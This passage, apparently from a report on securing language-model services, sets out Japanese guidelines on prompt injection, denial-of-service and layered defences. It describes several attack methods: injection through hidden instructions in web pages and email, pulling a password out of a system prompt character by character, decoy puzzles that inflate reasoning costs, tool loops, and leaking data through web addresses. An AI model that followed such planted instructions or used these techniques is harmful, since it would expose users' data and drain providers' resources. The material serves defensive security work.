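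Developers can't apply permissions in the same way to what a model learned in training, because every user gets answers from the same parameters. The ministry therefore advises against fine-tuning on confidential information that the model should not output. A company that wants only its lawyers to see certain contracts should keep those contracts in a retrieval store, where software can check who is asking.

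Permissions don't prevent every leak. An instruction hidden in an email can make an assistant send out files that its user is allowed to read.

### Logs and intermediaries

The ministry also recommends keeping audit logs, so that after an attack an operator can trace what happened. If a log records full prompts, retrieved passages and answers, it gathers secrets from many users and departments in one place. An engineer who isn't allowed to open the salary file might still find its contents in the log. An operator can restrict who reads the logs, delete them after a set period, and record which file the model used without copying its text.

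Users may not know everyone who handles their messages. In its September report, Anthropic alleges that proxy services often saved conversations without their users' knowledge and sold them to laboratories as training data. It also alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI sent their customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. Internazionale reports that some of these conversations contained sensitive information. If so, those customers' sensitive information reached a company they had not chosen to deal with.

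### Why passwords don't belong in prompts

A developer might put a database password in the system prompt so that the model can look up orders, and instruct the model never to reveal it. The model may reveal it anyway. A filter can block any answer that contains the exact password, but a user might get the model to spell the password backwards or give it one character at a time.

The developer can avoid this by keeping the password in the orchestrator. When a customer asks about order 4417, the model writes only a request to look up that order. The orchestrator checks that the order belongs to the customer, adds the password, and sends the request to the database. The model receives only the result, so no prompt can make it reveal the password. An attacker might still get the model to request another customer's order, so the orchestrator has to check who owns it.

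Attackers search for credentials on a large scale. Anthropic describes one criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In another case, attackers spent about three weeks using a stolen key to an AI service to attack other organisations. A key extracted from a system prompt is just as useful to them and works until the operator notices and replaces it.

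## Keeping the service available

A criminal with a stolen key can use up computing time that the key's owner pays for. An attacker with an ordinary customer account can do similar damage by sending requests that take unusually heavy computation to answer. The service may then slow down, stop or cost more than the provider can afford, even if the attacker learns no secrets and changes no answers.

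### Why some requests cost far more than others

An image classifier does nearly the same calculations for every picture of a given size. A language model runs again for each token it writes, so the work depends on how long the answer turns out to be. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of one request as

κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens),

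where κ is the average cost of a token. Reasoning tokens are the intermediate working that some models write before they answer. Companies often hide them, so two identical answers can differ greatly in cost without the user noticing, as Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) explain in *OverThink*. The formula is only a rough guide, because each new token also takes more work as the text before it grows.

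Agents add a further cost. After each tool call, the orchestrator usually adds the result to the conversation and runs the model on the whole text again. Suppose the first input has 1,000 tokens and every tool result adds 2,000. Ten runs of the model then process 100,000 input tokens in total, twenty process 400,000 and a hundred process 10 million. Doubling the number of runs quadruples the total, because the model processes the early results again every time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the general formula. With N runs, a first input of P tokens and tool results of T tokens, the total is

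N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T.

### Sponge examples

In 2020, researchers introduced sponge examples, which are inputs chosen to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. They increased the energy use of language models by a factor of up to 26 and their response time by a factor of up to 30. The researchers also tested Microsoft's online translation service, where a 50-character input could raise the response time from one millisecond to six seconds.

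Part of the effect comes from how software splits text into tokens. An unfamiliar string breaks into many tokens, while a common word may need only one. In the researchers' example, the rare word "athazagoraphobia" took four tokens, and a single typing error raised this to seven. Strange inputs could also produce very long outputs, and the translator sometimes produced thousands of characters from an input of 50. To find such inputs, the researchers timed many candidates, kept the slowest tenth, and recombined and altered them. This method requires no knowledge of the model's parameters.

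Image classifiers were much less vulnerable because the software first scales every picture to the same size. Their energy use rose by only 1% to 3%.

Better sponge examples take longer to test, which slows the search for them. The search can take prohibitively long for an attacker who can only send queries, according to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025). Someone who controls part of the training can instead make a model slower on every input, as Cinà, Demontis and colleagues showed in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022).

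### Reasoning that goes on too long

Reasoning models give attackers more opportunity to drive up a service's resource use, because the length of a model's output depends on its own reasoning. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such models may produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2 + 3.

Kumar and colleagues hid decoy problems in material that a model retrieves, such as web pages. The model worked through the decoy and then answered the user's question correctly. Reasoning tokens increased by factors of 13 and 46 on two sets of factual questions, and by a factor of 12 on a set of stories that require several steps of inference. When asked when the first human landed on Mars, one model used 384 tokens without the attack and 10,624 with it. A user on a flat subscription gets a correct answer at no extra charge and has little reason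 to report a problem.

Models can reason longer on problems that people find easier than on very hard ones. Three models averaged 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that puzzles with many small, easily checked steps lead a model to keep finding mistakes and going back, while on very hard problems it can't check its steps and so stops exploring sooner.

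Liu and colleagues studied an attacker who types the prompt directly. They trained a language model to write short, natural-looking prompts that cause long reasoning. Instead of waiting for each long reply, they used a small network to predict its length in about 0.2 milliseconds. The prompts produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens across the reasoning models they tested, including commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the effect may not carry over to every model or setting. When Kumar and colleagues compared this attack with their own on OpenAI's o1, Liu and colleagues' attack increased reasoning only slightly.

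### Overload, runaway bills and exhausted quotas

The communications ministry describes three forms of denial of service against language models. An attacker can overload the computing resources, run up the provider's bill, or use up a quota that all the provider's customers share. A provider that is well protected against one may still be exposed to the others.

Liu and colleagues simulated an overload attack on a server with eight graphics processors and a limit of about 32,000 tokens per reply. When 10% of requests were malicious, those requests took 64.3% of the computing time, and the server handled half as many ordinary requests per minute. When 1% were malicious, they could still take 20.7% of the time. However, the simulated server finished each request before starting the next, and the ordinary requests were short factual questions. Both choices make the attack look more damaging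 than it would be on many real services.

Modern servers use continuous batching, generating the next token for many requests together and admitting a new request as soon as another finishes. A long answer therefore doesn't hold up the whole queue. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) reports that attacks that only lengthen answers are largely ineffective against such servers. But requests in a batch share memory, and longer ones need more of it. The paper's attack fills this memory so that new requests have to wait, then forces the server to keep interrupting requests already in progress. On vLLM, a program for running language models, this made the first token of a reply take up to 742 times as long to arrive.

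An attacker can run up a large bill even when the server can handle the load. At $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token reply costs half a cent, while a 50,000-token reply forced by an attacker costs 50 cents. A hundred thousand such requests cost $50,000 instead of $500. If customers pay a flat $20 a month, 40 forced replies use up one customer's fee. Charging by the token moves this cost to the customer, which deters attackers who use their own accounts. It doesn't deter attackers who use a stolen key or hide a decoy in a web page that other people's assistants read.

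Tools can increase the bill further. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text that a tool server sends to an agent, so that the agent made a long chain of calls before finishing its task. This raised the cost of a query by a factor of up to 658.

In *OverServe* (2026), Yu, Mamo and colleagues describe an attack in which every tool result is true. A customer adds a tool that reports whether the company's staff directory has finished updating, then asks the agent to create a chat channel and confirm that the directory is up to date. If other activity keeps changing the directory, the tool keeps reporting "pending" and the agent keeps checking. In one test, the agent made 200 tool calls instead of 5 before a fixed limit stopped it. Neither the tool nor the request caused this alone, so a reviewer who examined them separately could approve both. The tests used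 selected tasks and a simulated status service, and the attack works only if the provider accepts tools from its customers.

An attacker can exhaust a quota without overloading any computer. Suppose a provider serves all its customers through one key to a supplier's model, and the supplier limits that key to 2 million output tokens a minute. That is enough for 4,000 ordinary replies of 500 tokens, but only 40 replies of 50,000 tokens. Once an attacker uses up the quota, the supplier rejects requests from all the provider's customers until the next minute. The tokens cost only $20, so an alarm for large bills might not go off in time.

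### Limits and the users they turn away

A provider can limit each of the resources that these attacks consume, but each limit can also affect people with ordinary needs.

| Measure | What it restricts | Who else it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | Floods of requests | An office whose staff share one account |
| Tokens per request | Very long inputs, reasoning and answers | A lawyer with a long contract |
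| Time per request | Slow requests of any kind | Someone with a hard question at a busy hour |
| Tool calls per task | Endless checking | A researcher searching hundreds of files |
| Total spending | The size of the bill | Everyone who arrives after the money runs out |
| Separate quota for each customer | One customer's use of the shared supply | A shop with a sudden rush of orders |
| Reduced fallback mode | Use of the most expensive functions | Anyone who needs the full model |

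The ministry's annex recommends limiting the length of inputs and outputs as well as the request rate, because ten requests a minute with 50,000-token replies cost as much as 1,000 ordinary ones. With a limit of 4,000 tokens per reply, the 100,000 forced requests would cost at most $4,000 instead of $50,000. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, lowering the limit from about 32,000 tokens to 4,000 reduced the attacker's share of computing time from 64.3% to 27.4%. But they warn that such a low limit cuts off legitimate long answers. If the limit falls in the middle of the reasoning, a user may pay for thousands of tokens and receive no answer.

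For image classifiers, the annex suggests setting a time limit based on how long normal inputs take, and planning for the slowest case as well as the average one. When time runs out, a photo app can return an error, but a car that relies on its vision system needs a safe response, such as slowing to a stop.

Limits on tool calls and spending are hard to set because legitimate tasks vary so much. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the most expensive harmless session cost $0.025. On a separate set of 24 workflows, an agent with a limit of $0.10, four times that amount, completed only 13. It completed 22 under a policy that released more money as the task progressed.

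They also looked for ways to keep earlier tool results using fewer tokens. Deleting old results saved tokens, but the agent then completed only 2 of the 12 tasks that depended on them. Compressing the results instead let it complete 10 with one supplier's model and 11 with another's.

A spending limit for the whole service can also let an attacker who runs up the bill cause an outage. If the provider stops serving requests once it has spent $1,000 in a day, an attacker who triggers 2,000 replies at 50 cents each shuts out every customer for the rest of the day. Separate limits for each customer contain the damage, provided the attacker can't open many accounts.

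Giving each customer a separate quota involves a similar compromise. If a provider divides 2 million tokens a minute equally among 500 customers, each gets 4,000, which may not cover a single long answer. Few customers are busy at the same time, so the provider could raise each limit to 40,000, but then 50 accounts acting together could use up the entire supply.

When usage nears a limit, the provider can switch to a reduced service instead of refusing everyone. It might use a smaller model, turn off web search, or answer questions about orders directly from the database. Customers with simple questions may hardly notice, while those with difficult ones get worse answers or have to wait. An attacker could trigger the switch if the smaller model is easier to manipulate, so the fallback needs the same permissions and output checks as the full service.

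### Why ordinary code can enforce the limits

The program that runs a language model can count the tokens the model produces and stop running it at a set limit, such as 4,000. A prompt can influence which token the model produces next, but it cannot change the program's counter. The same applies to a counter for tool calls, provided the orchestrator keeps it and the agent has no permission to alter it.

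The ministry's annex also includes a sample system prompt that forbids commands that use a lot of resources, such as endless repetition. Like any rule in a system prompt, this one influences the model but doesn't guarantee that it will comply.

Counting tokens also avoids having to judge whether a request is malicious, which is difficult because long reasoning about a decoy puzzle can look much like long reasoning about a customer's real problem. Liu and colleagues tested filters that examined both the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of the reply. The filters caught only 1.6% of the attacks on one model. A token limit stops the attacks they missed at the same point as any other request.

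With such limits in place, a provider can calculate its maximum cost. If 500 customers may each send 100 requests a day, with at most 4,000 output tokens per request, the output costs at most $2,000 a day at $10 per million tokens, whatever prompts the customers send. The software has to count hidden reasoning, retries and calls to other models toward these limits, and the provider needs similar limits for input tokens and paid tools.

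Many developers may not have built such limits. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of code that connects tools to AI applications and found signs of any relevant safeguard in only 71. Some services may enforce limits in other software that the scan didn't cover.

The $2,000 maximum also doesn't control who uses the service. If attackers control 50 of the 500 accounts, they can use a tenth of the daily allowance without exceeding any limit. Unless the provider also limits short bursts, they can send all their requests in the same minute and leave other customers waiting.

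## How a service provider keeps a system under control

A token limit works no matter how badly a model misjudges a request, because ordinary software counts the tokens. A provider can also use ordinary software to protect much of the rest of a service. The provider often cannot retrain the model it buys, but it chooses which files, websites and tools to connect to the model, and which conditions must be met before an action goes ahead.

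### What the two ministries ask of providers

In the *AI Guidelines for Business*, the two Japanese ministries ask a provider to check first whether an AI system suits its intended service. Before launch, the provider should build in security measures that fit the technology, keep to the uses the developer intended, and examine how its customers' circumstances differ from what the developer expected. For example, a model that its developer tested on office summaries may not suit a hospital. The provider should also document the system's architecture and data processing, so that someone can later trace how the system reached a decision.

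After launch, the provider should track new kinds of attack, deal with vulnerabilities, and periodically check that customers use the service for proper purposes. It should tell customers about foreseeable risks, failures and their causes, and the reasons for any update. The ministries also expect it to control changes to the system and its settings.

The protection a service needs depends on how likely and how serious the harm would be. The ministries warn that too many measures can reduce the benefits of AI or discourage its use. They set no numerical threshold, so each provider has to judge what is enough. They put practical methods in an appendix, and the communications ministry's technical guidelines add more detail on language models.

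### Six measures against two attacks

The communications ministry concentrates on prompt injection and denial of service, because an attacker can attempt either just by typing a prompt. It sets out six main measures against these attacks. The developer is responsible for the first and the provider for the other five.

| Measure | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|
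| Training the model to resist improper instructions | yes | yes | yes |
| Restrictive system prompt | yes | yes | yes |
| Check on the user's prompt | yes | yes | yes |
| Check on retrieved material | | yes | |
| Check on the output | yes | yes | |
| Limited permissions for the orchestrator and retrieval store | yes | yes | |

An empty cell does not mean that no measure exists. Rate limits and shorter answers also help against overload, for instance.

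The first five measures depend on the model behaving well or on a check detecting a problem. Permissions still work when both fail. In an example from the ministry's annex, a user asks a chatbot to delete every file on a server, and the model writes the command and passes it to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator runs with an administrator's rights, the server deletes the files. Under least privilege, the orchestrator has only the rights it needs for its task, and the server blocks the deletion of any file those rights don't cover.

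The annex also covers pictures, since many chatbots now accept them. One suggested check reduces the number of colours in a picture and compares the model's output for both versions. With 8 levels per colour instead of 256, values of 100 and 104 become the same, so a faint perturbation may disappear and the output may change. The ministry describes the defences against perturbed pictures as established to some extent. That is generous, because adaptive attacks have often defeated published defences. The ministry also cautions that defences for image classifiers may not work for vision-language models.

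### Checking what others supply

A provider that obtains a model from another company should examine what the developer has disclosed about the model's security. The ministry also suggests testing the model with tools such as the one published by Japan's AI Safety Institute. The ministry describes an online game in which the National Institute of Informatics invited people to attack language models. The game produced about 58,000 records, including 8,911 successful attacks. Researchers can use these records to build better tests.

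Developers differ in what they disclose, which makes models hard to compare. In the public consultation on the draft guidelines, which ran from 26 December 2025 to 29 January 2026, the consumer group NACS proposed a standard disclosure form like the safety data sheets that accompany chemicals. The ministry said it would bear this in mind for future policy.

The Japan Association of New Economy and the internet company Rakuten commented that the ministry should call checks on training data indispensable. The ministry kept its weaker wording, that such checks are important in some cases, because the need for them depends on the system's purpose.

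In more than a dozen comments, individuals objected to how the guidelines describe data poisoning. Many were artists, or people speaking for artists, who add faint noise to their pictures to stop developers from training on them without permission. They feared that companies would treat this as an attack. The ministry replied that it describes attacks in general and does not decide whether a particular act is one. A developer that trains only on material supplied with the owners' consent would avoid most of this conflict and know more about where its data came from.

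### Why the measures have to overlap

The ministry tells companies to combine several measures, because some threats remain even with all of them in place.

Suppose a service has three checks, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the checks failed independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. But suppose 5% of attacks look so much like ordinary office notes that every check misses them. Slightly more than 5% of attacks would then get past all three, about 50 times as many, even if each check still missed only 10% overall. An attacker who can experiment will look for attacks that every check misses. Adding a fourth check that works like the others may therefore help less than removing a permission the chatbot doesn't need.

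False alarms also add up. If each of three checks wrongly blocks a different 1% of harmless messages, together they block 3%. The Japan Association of New Economy told the ministry about a test in which a harassment detector flagged every legitimate exchange about a company's own content. The association asked for checks that companies can adjust to their use, and the ministry noted the request but did not change the text.

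The ministry recommends red teaming to find threats missed during design. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, complained that the draft had too little about whether measures work once a provider has installed them. The ministry added in a footnote that red teaming is also important for checking this.

### A public chatbot that reads the web

The ministry works through two examples. The second is a chatbot that anyone outside the company can use, built on another company's model and able to look up public information on the internet. Its data flow is:

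user → input check → orchestrator → website → check on retrieved page → orchestrator → model → output check → user

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot whether a product has been recalled, and the orchestrator finds a page where an attacker has hidden instructions.

| Stage | Measure | How an attacker may get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's question | Reject improper instructions and very long inputs | The question is innocent, so there is nothing to reject |
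| Retrieved page | Look for hidden instructions and mark the page as outside material | Word the instruction like ordinary product information |
| Model | Safety training and a restrictive system prompt | Find wording that the training did not cover |
| Answer | Look for secrets and forbidden content | Make the model state a falsehood that contains neither |

The input check can also fail when the user is the attacker. Hirota Kaihatsu, a small software company, gave the ministry the example of a user who asks about recent security holes, receives an answer, and then types "try that one". Another user might type the same words after asking for a game to play. A filter that reads only the latest message cannot tell these requests apart. The company argued that small firms that only pass messages to someone else's model have little chance of detecting malice. The ministry answered that its guidelines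 do not determine who is responsible for a threat.

If every check fails, the attacker can make the chatbot tell customers that a recalled product is safe, or send them to a fraudulent website. The attacker may also obtain a paraphrase of the system prompt that the output check doesn't detect. But the chatbot has no access to customer records or payments, so the attacker can't use it to expose or change them.

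This may be why the ministry lists permission controls for its other example, a chatbot that searches a company's internal files, but not for the public chatbot. But even a chatbot that only reads the web has permissions worth restricting. If the orchestrator runs inside the company's network, a fooled model might cause it to fetch an internal page that outsiders cannot open. The provider can prevent this by restricting the orchestrator to public addresses or to a list of approved sites.

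A web address can also carry information out. A manipulated model might request a page on the attacker's server with the customer's last message written into the address, and the server would record it. The customer's browser can leak the message in the same way if it automatically loads a picture from such an address in the chatbot's answer. The annex suggests asking the user before the browser connects to an outside server. Blocking outside pictures would be safer, since many users won't know which servers to trust.

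### Designing for a model that an attacker has fooled

The most important design decision is to assume that some manipulation will succeed, and to limit what the system can do when that happens. These limits matter much more if the company also lets its public chatbot handle orders and refunds, because a manipulated model could then take actions as well as mislead people.

The first step is to restrict permissions in the database. The annex recommends a role that can read records but not change them, if the task only requires reading. In a database of 100,000 customers, a read-only role could still expose every customer's record, so the annex also recommends row-level security, which makes the database return only the rows a user is allowed to see. The customer's identity has to come from the login system rather than the model, because an attacker could manipulate the model into supplying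 another customer's identity.

The provider can also avoid giving the model a general tool when a narrow one will do. Fujitsu objected that the annex's examples include models that write database or operating-system commands, and said companies should avoid such designs because they are too risky. The ministry replied that companies can be expected to build them, so the annex should show how to protect them. Fujitsu's advice is better for the refund chatbot. The provider can give it only two functions, "look up this order" and "request a refund", so that no prompt can make it write a command that deletes the database.

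Human approval can stop a harmful action that the permissions allow. NACS asked the ministry to make confirmation a standard requirement for irreversible actions, such as making payments and signing contracts. Another commenter warned that people who receive too many requests stop checking them properly. In response to both comments, the ministry revised one sentence to say that asking users each time can be effective, taking into account how much the action affects them. A provider might therefore ask users to confirm a payment but not every search. Ordinary software should write the confirmation message from the actual request, including the real amount and recipient, because a manipulated model could describe the action falsely.

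Isolation keeps one successful attack from spreading. The annex recommends restricting who can add documents to the retrieval store and giving different users or groups separate areas of it, so that a search in one area cannot return documents from another. Likewise, the chatbot should not carry text from one customer's conversation into another's.

The provider has more time to notice a mistake if the system's actions can be cancelled or undone. The refund system could hold each refund for an hour before paying it, and a deleted order could stay in a recovery folder for 30 days. A leak of a customer's address cannot be undone, so reading sensitive data needs strict limits even though it does not change the data.

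Finally, the provider needs a way to stop the system that works whatever the model does. Telling a manipulated model to stop is unreliable, but an operator can cancel the credentials that the orchestrator uses to reach the payment system. Separate switches for web access, refunds and the whole chatbot also help. NACS pointed out that an outage of a public, medical or financial service can endanger people who rely on it, so such services also need a telephone line or another way to serve customers while the chatbot is off.

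### AI agents and the guidelines' scope

One of the main complaints in the consultation was that the ministry had excluded AI agents from its technical guidelines. Cisco called this inconsistent, because the ministry names agents as a source of new threats in the same guidelines. It also argued that the ministry's diagram would already describe an agent if the orchestrator fed each tool's result back to the model and let it continue. Fujitsu made a similar point and asked for at least minimal advice, since companies and local governments were adopting agents quickly. One individual wanted the government to halt the use of generative AI and agents until it had passed laws to control them.

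The ministry replied that an orchestrator follows a plan people defined in advance, whereas an agent reasons about its surroundings and decides for itself what to do. The distinction is reasonable, but many products fall between the two. For example, a chatbot that can decide to search again after reading a page chooses some of its own steps.

Least privilege, approval and shutdown also apply to agents, but the guidelines lack advice on problems that arise only with agents. The consulting firm PwC gave the example of an agent that passes a user's request to a second agent. If the second agent has wider permissions and doesn't know whose request it is handling, the user may receive data they are not allowed to see. PwC wanted the user's permissions to stay attached to the request throughout. The ministry answered that agents were out of scope and that it would keep watching the technology.

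### Noticing an attack and recovering from it

Suppose a customer reports that an operator's public chatbot sent her to a fraudulent website. With good logs, the operator can find out which page the chatbot had read, which versions of the model and system prompt were running, and who else received an answer based on that page. It can then block the page, turn off web access if other pages may be affected, and warn the other customers. Without logs, the operator may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake by the model.

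The Japan Association of New Economy warned that logging everything could make employees feel watched and expose ideas they had not yet shared. The ministry answered that, according to a footnote, what a company can keep and who may read it depend on the system's purpose. NACS asked the ministry to recognise logs as evidence in disputes with consumers and to recommend that consumers be able to download their own conversations, but the ministry adopted neither proposal.

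Some attacks are too fast for a person to stop. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, told the ministry that one ransomware campaign using AI agents took about 25 minutes from reconnaissance to break-in. A provider can let software respond first, for example by suspending refunds when hourly refunds reach five times the usual number. An attacker could trigger this to disrupt the service, so a person should review each suspension soon afterwards.

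Recovery depends on the cause. An engineer can patch a faulty permission check, but no patch fully removes a model's weakness to prompt injection. After such an attack, the provider has to add a check, narrow a permission or withdraw a function. If the problem came with a new model version, the provider can return to the previous one. If poisoned training data caused it, the developer may have to retrain the model on a clean copy of the data, because returning to an older version doesn't help if that version was trained on the same poisoned data.

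A provider can return to an earlier version only if it has kept that version and, for a hosted model, if the supplier still offers it. The model's behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the checks and the retrieval store, so restoring an old model under a new system prompt could produce an untested combination. PwC therefore asked the ministry to recommend version control, change approval and rollback for system prompts and guardrails. The ministry restated the scope of the guidelines in reply and did not add the recommendation, although the *AI Guidelines for Business* recommend change and configuration management to providers in general terms.

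The ministry advises reviewing the measures when the underlying model changes or learns from new data, and leaves the frequency to each company, taking cost into account. The security company MOTEX wanted a review whenever any part of the system changes. That would cost more, but it would catch a common kind of risk that arises when the model itself stays the same. For example, if a provider connects a refund tool to an unchanged model, a prompt injection that used to produce only a wrong answer may now cost the provider money.

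### Which rules are binding

Japan's guidelines are voluntary. NACS asked the ministry to insist on a minimum set of measures, consider making them a legal duty, and require stronger ones for government, medical and financial services. It cited the ministry's statement that threats are difficult to remove completely, and argued that these threats would grow if companies did nothing. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud computing and AI services, argued from the same limitation that companies should reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, because rules demanding more than technology can deliver would be impossible to follow. It also wanted the guidelines to divide responsibility among developers, providers and users. The ministry did not promise a legal duty or a division of responsibility.

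The European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223 in December 2025, with 13 security principles for AI across five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The last phase includes disposing of models and data safely, which the communications ministry's technical guidelines do not cover. Companies can adopt the standard voluntarily, and customers can require it in a contract. Under the standard, developers should tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators should pass this information on to users.

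The US standards institute NIST released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and ranks protective outcomes by priority. NIST has also been developing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses, such as a company running a language model or an agent. Neither creates a legal duty for private companies in general.

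The EU's AI Act is binding, and Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and assessing people's credit, but a chatbot that answers questions about products would usually fall outside this category. The Act uses "provider" differently from the Japanese ministries, to mean whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

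| Document | Legal force | How it treats weaknesses that remain |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Guidelines for Business* | Voluntary | Vulnerabilities cannot be completely eliminated, so companies take reasonable measures |
| Communications ministry's technical guidelines | Voluntary | Completely removing the causes of threats is difficult, so companies combine measures |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | Developers and operators disclose threats they cannot resolve |
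| NIST's draft profile | Voluntary for most companies | Companies set priorities among protective outcomes |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding for high-risk systems | Measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" |

Article 15(5) requires companies to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A duty to respond would make little sense if companies had to prevent every attack, so a successful attack does not by itself prove that a company broke the law. But a company that took no suitable measures could not excuse itself by saying that perfect security is impossible.

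### Telling users, and deciding not to offer a service

Customers cannot judge the remaining risk, because they don't know which model a chatbot uses or what it reads. NACS asked the ministry to recommend simple warnings, a place to ask questions, and a notice to consumers when someone discovers a serious flaw in the underlying model. The ministry replied that it had written the technical guidelines for developers and providers. That is a weak reason for leaving out these measures, since providers would give the warnings. In the *AI Guidelines for Business*, the two ministries do ask providers to publish foreseeable risks and incidents, so a provider that follows only the technical guidelines would miss part of what the government expects.

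A useful warning tells customers what to do. For example, "This assistant reads outside websites, so check recalls on the manufacturer's page" is more useful than "AI can make mistakes," which doesn't tell them what to do differently. But a warning does not make an unsafe service acceptable, particularly if customers have no practical way to check its answers.

A provider could estimate how often attacks will succeed before deciding whether to offer a function. Such estimates are unreliable, since adaptive attacks raised some success rates from 1% to over 95% in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Suppose the refund chatbot faces 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs the company $50. The company would lose $500 a year at a 1% success rate and $47,500 at 95%, and it might accept either loss. If the chatbot could instead change the bank account that receives a customer's $20,000 payment, the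 losses at those rates would be $200,000 and $19 million.

A provider should ask what would happen if every attack succeeded. If software limits a customer service chatbot to 100 refunds of $50 a day, the chatbot can't pay out more than $5,000 before someone reviews the day's transactions. If the provider can't find a similar way to limit the damage from changes to bank details, it should not let the chatbot make them. The chatbot can still explain the procedure and direct the customer to a page where ordinary software checks her identity and makes the change.
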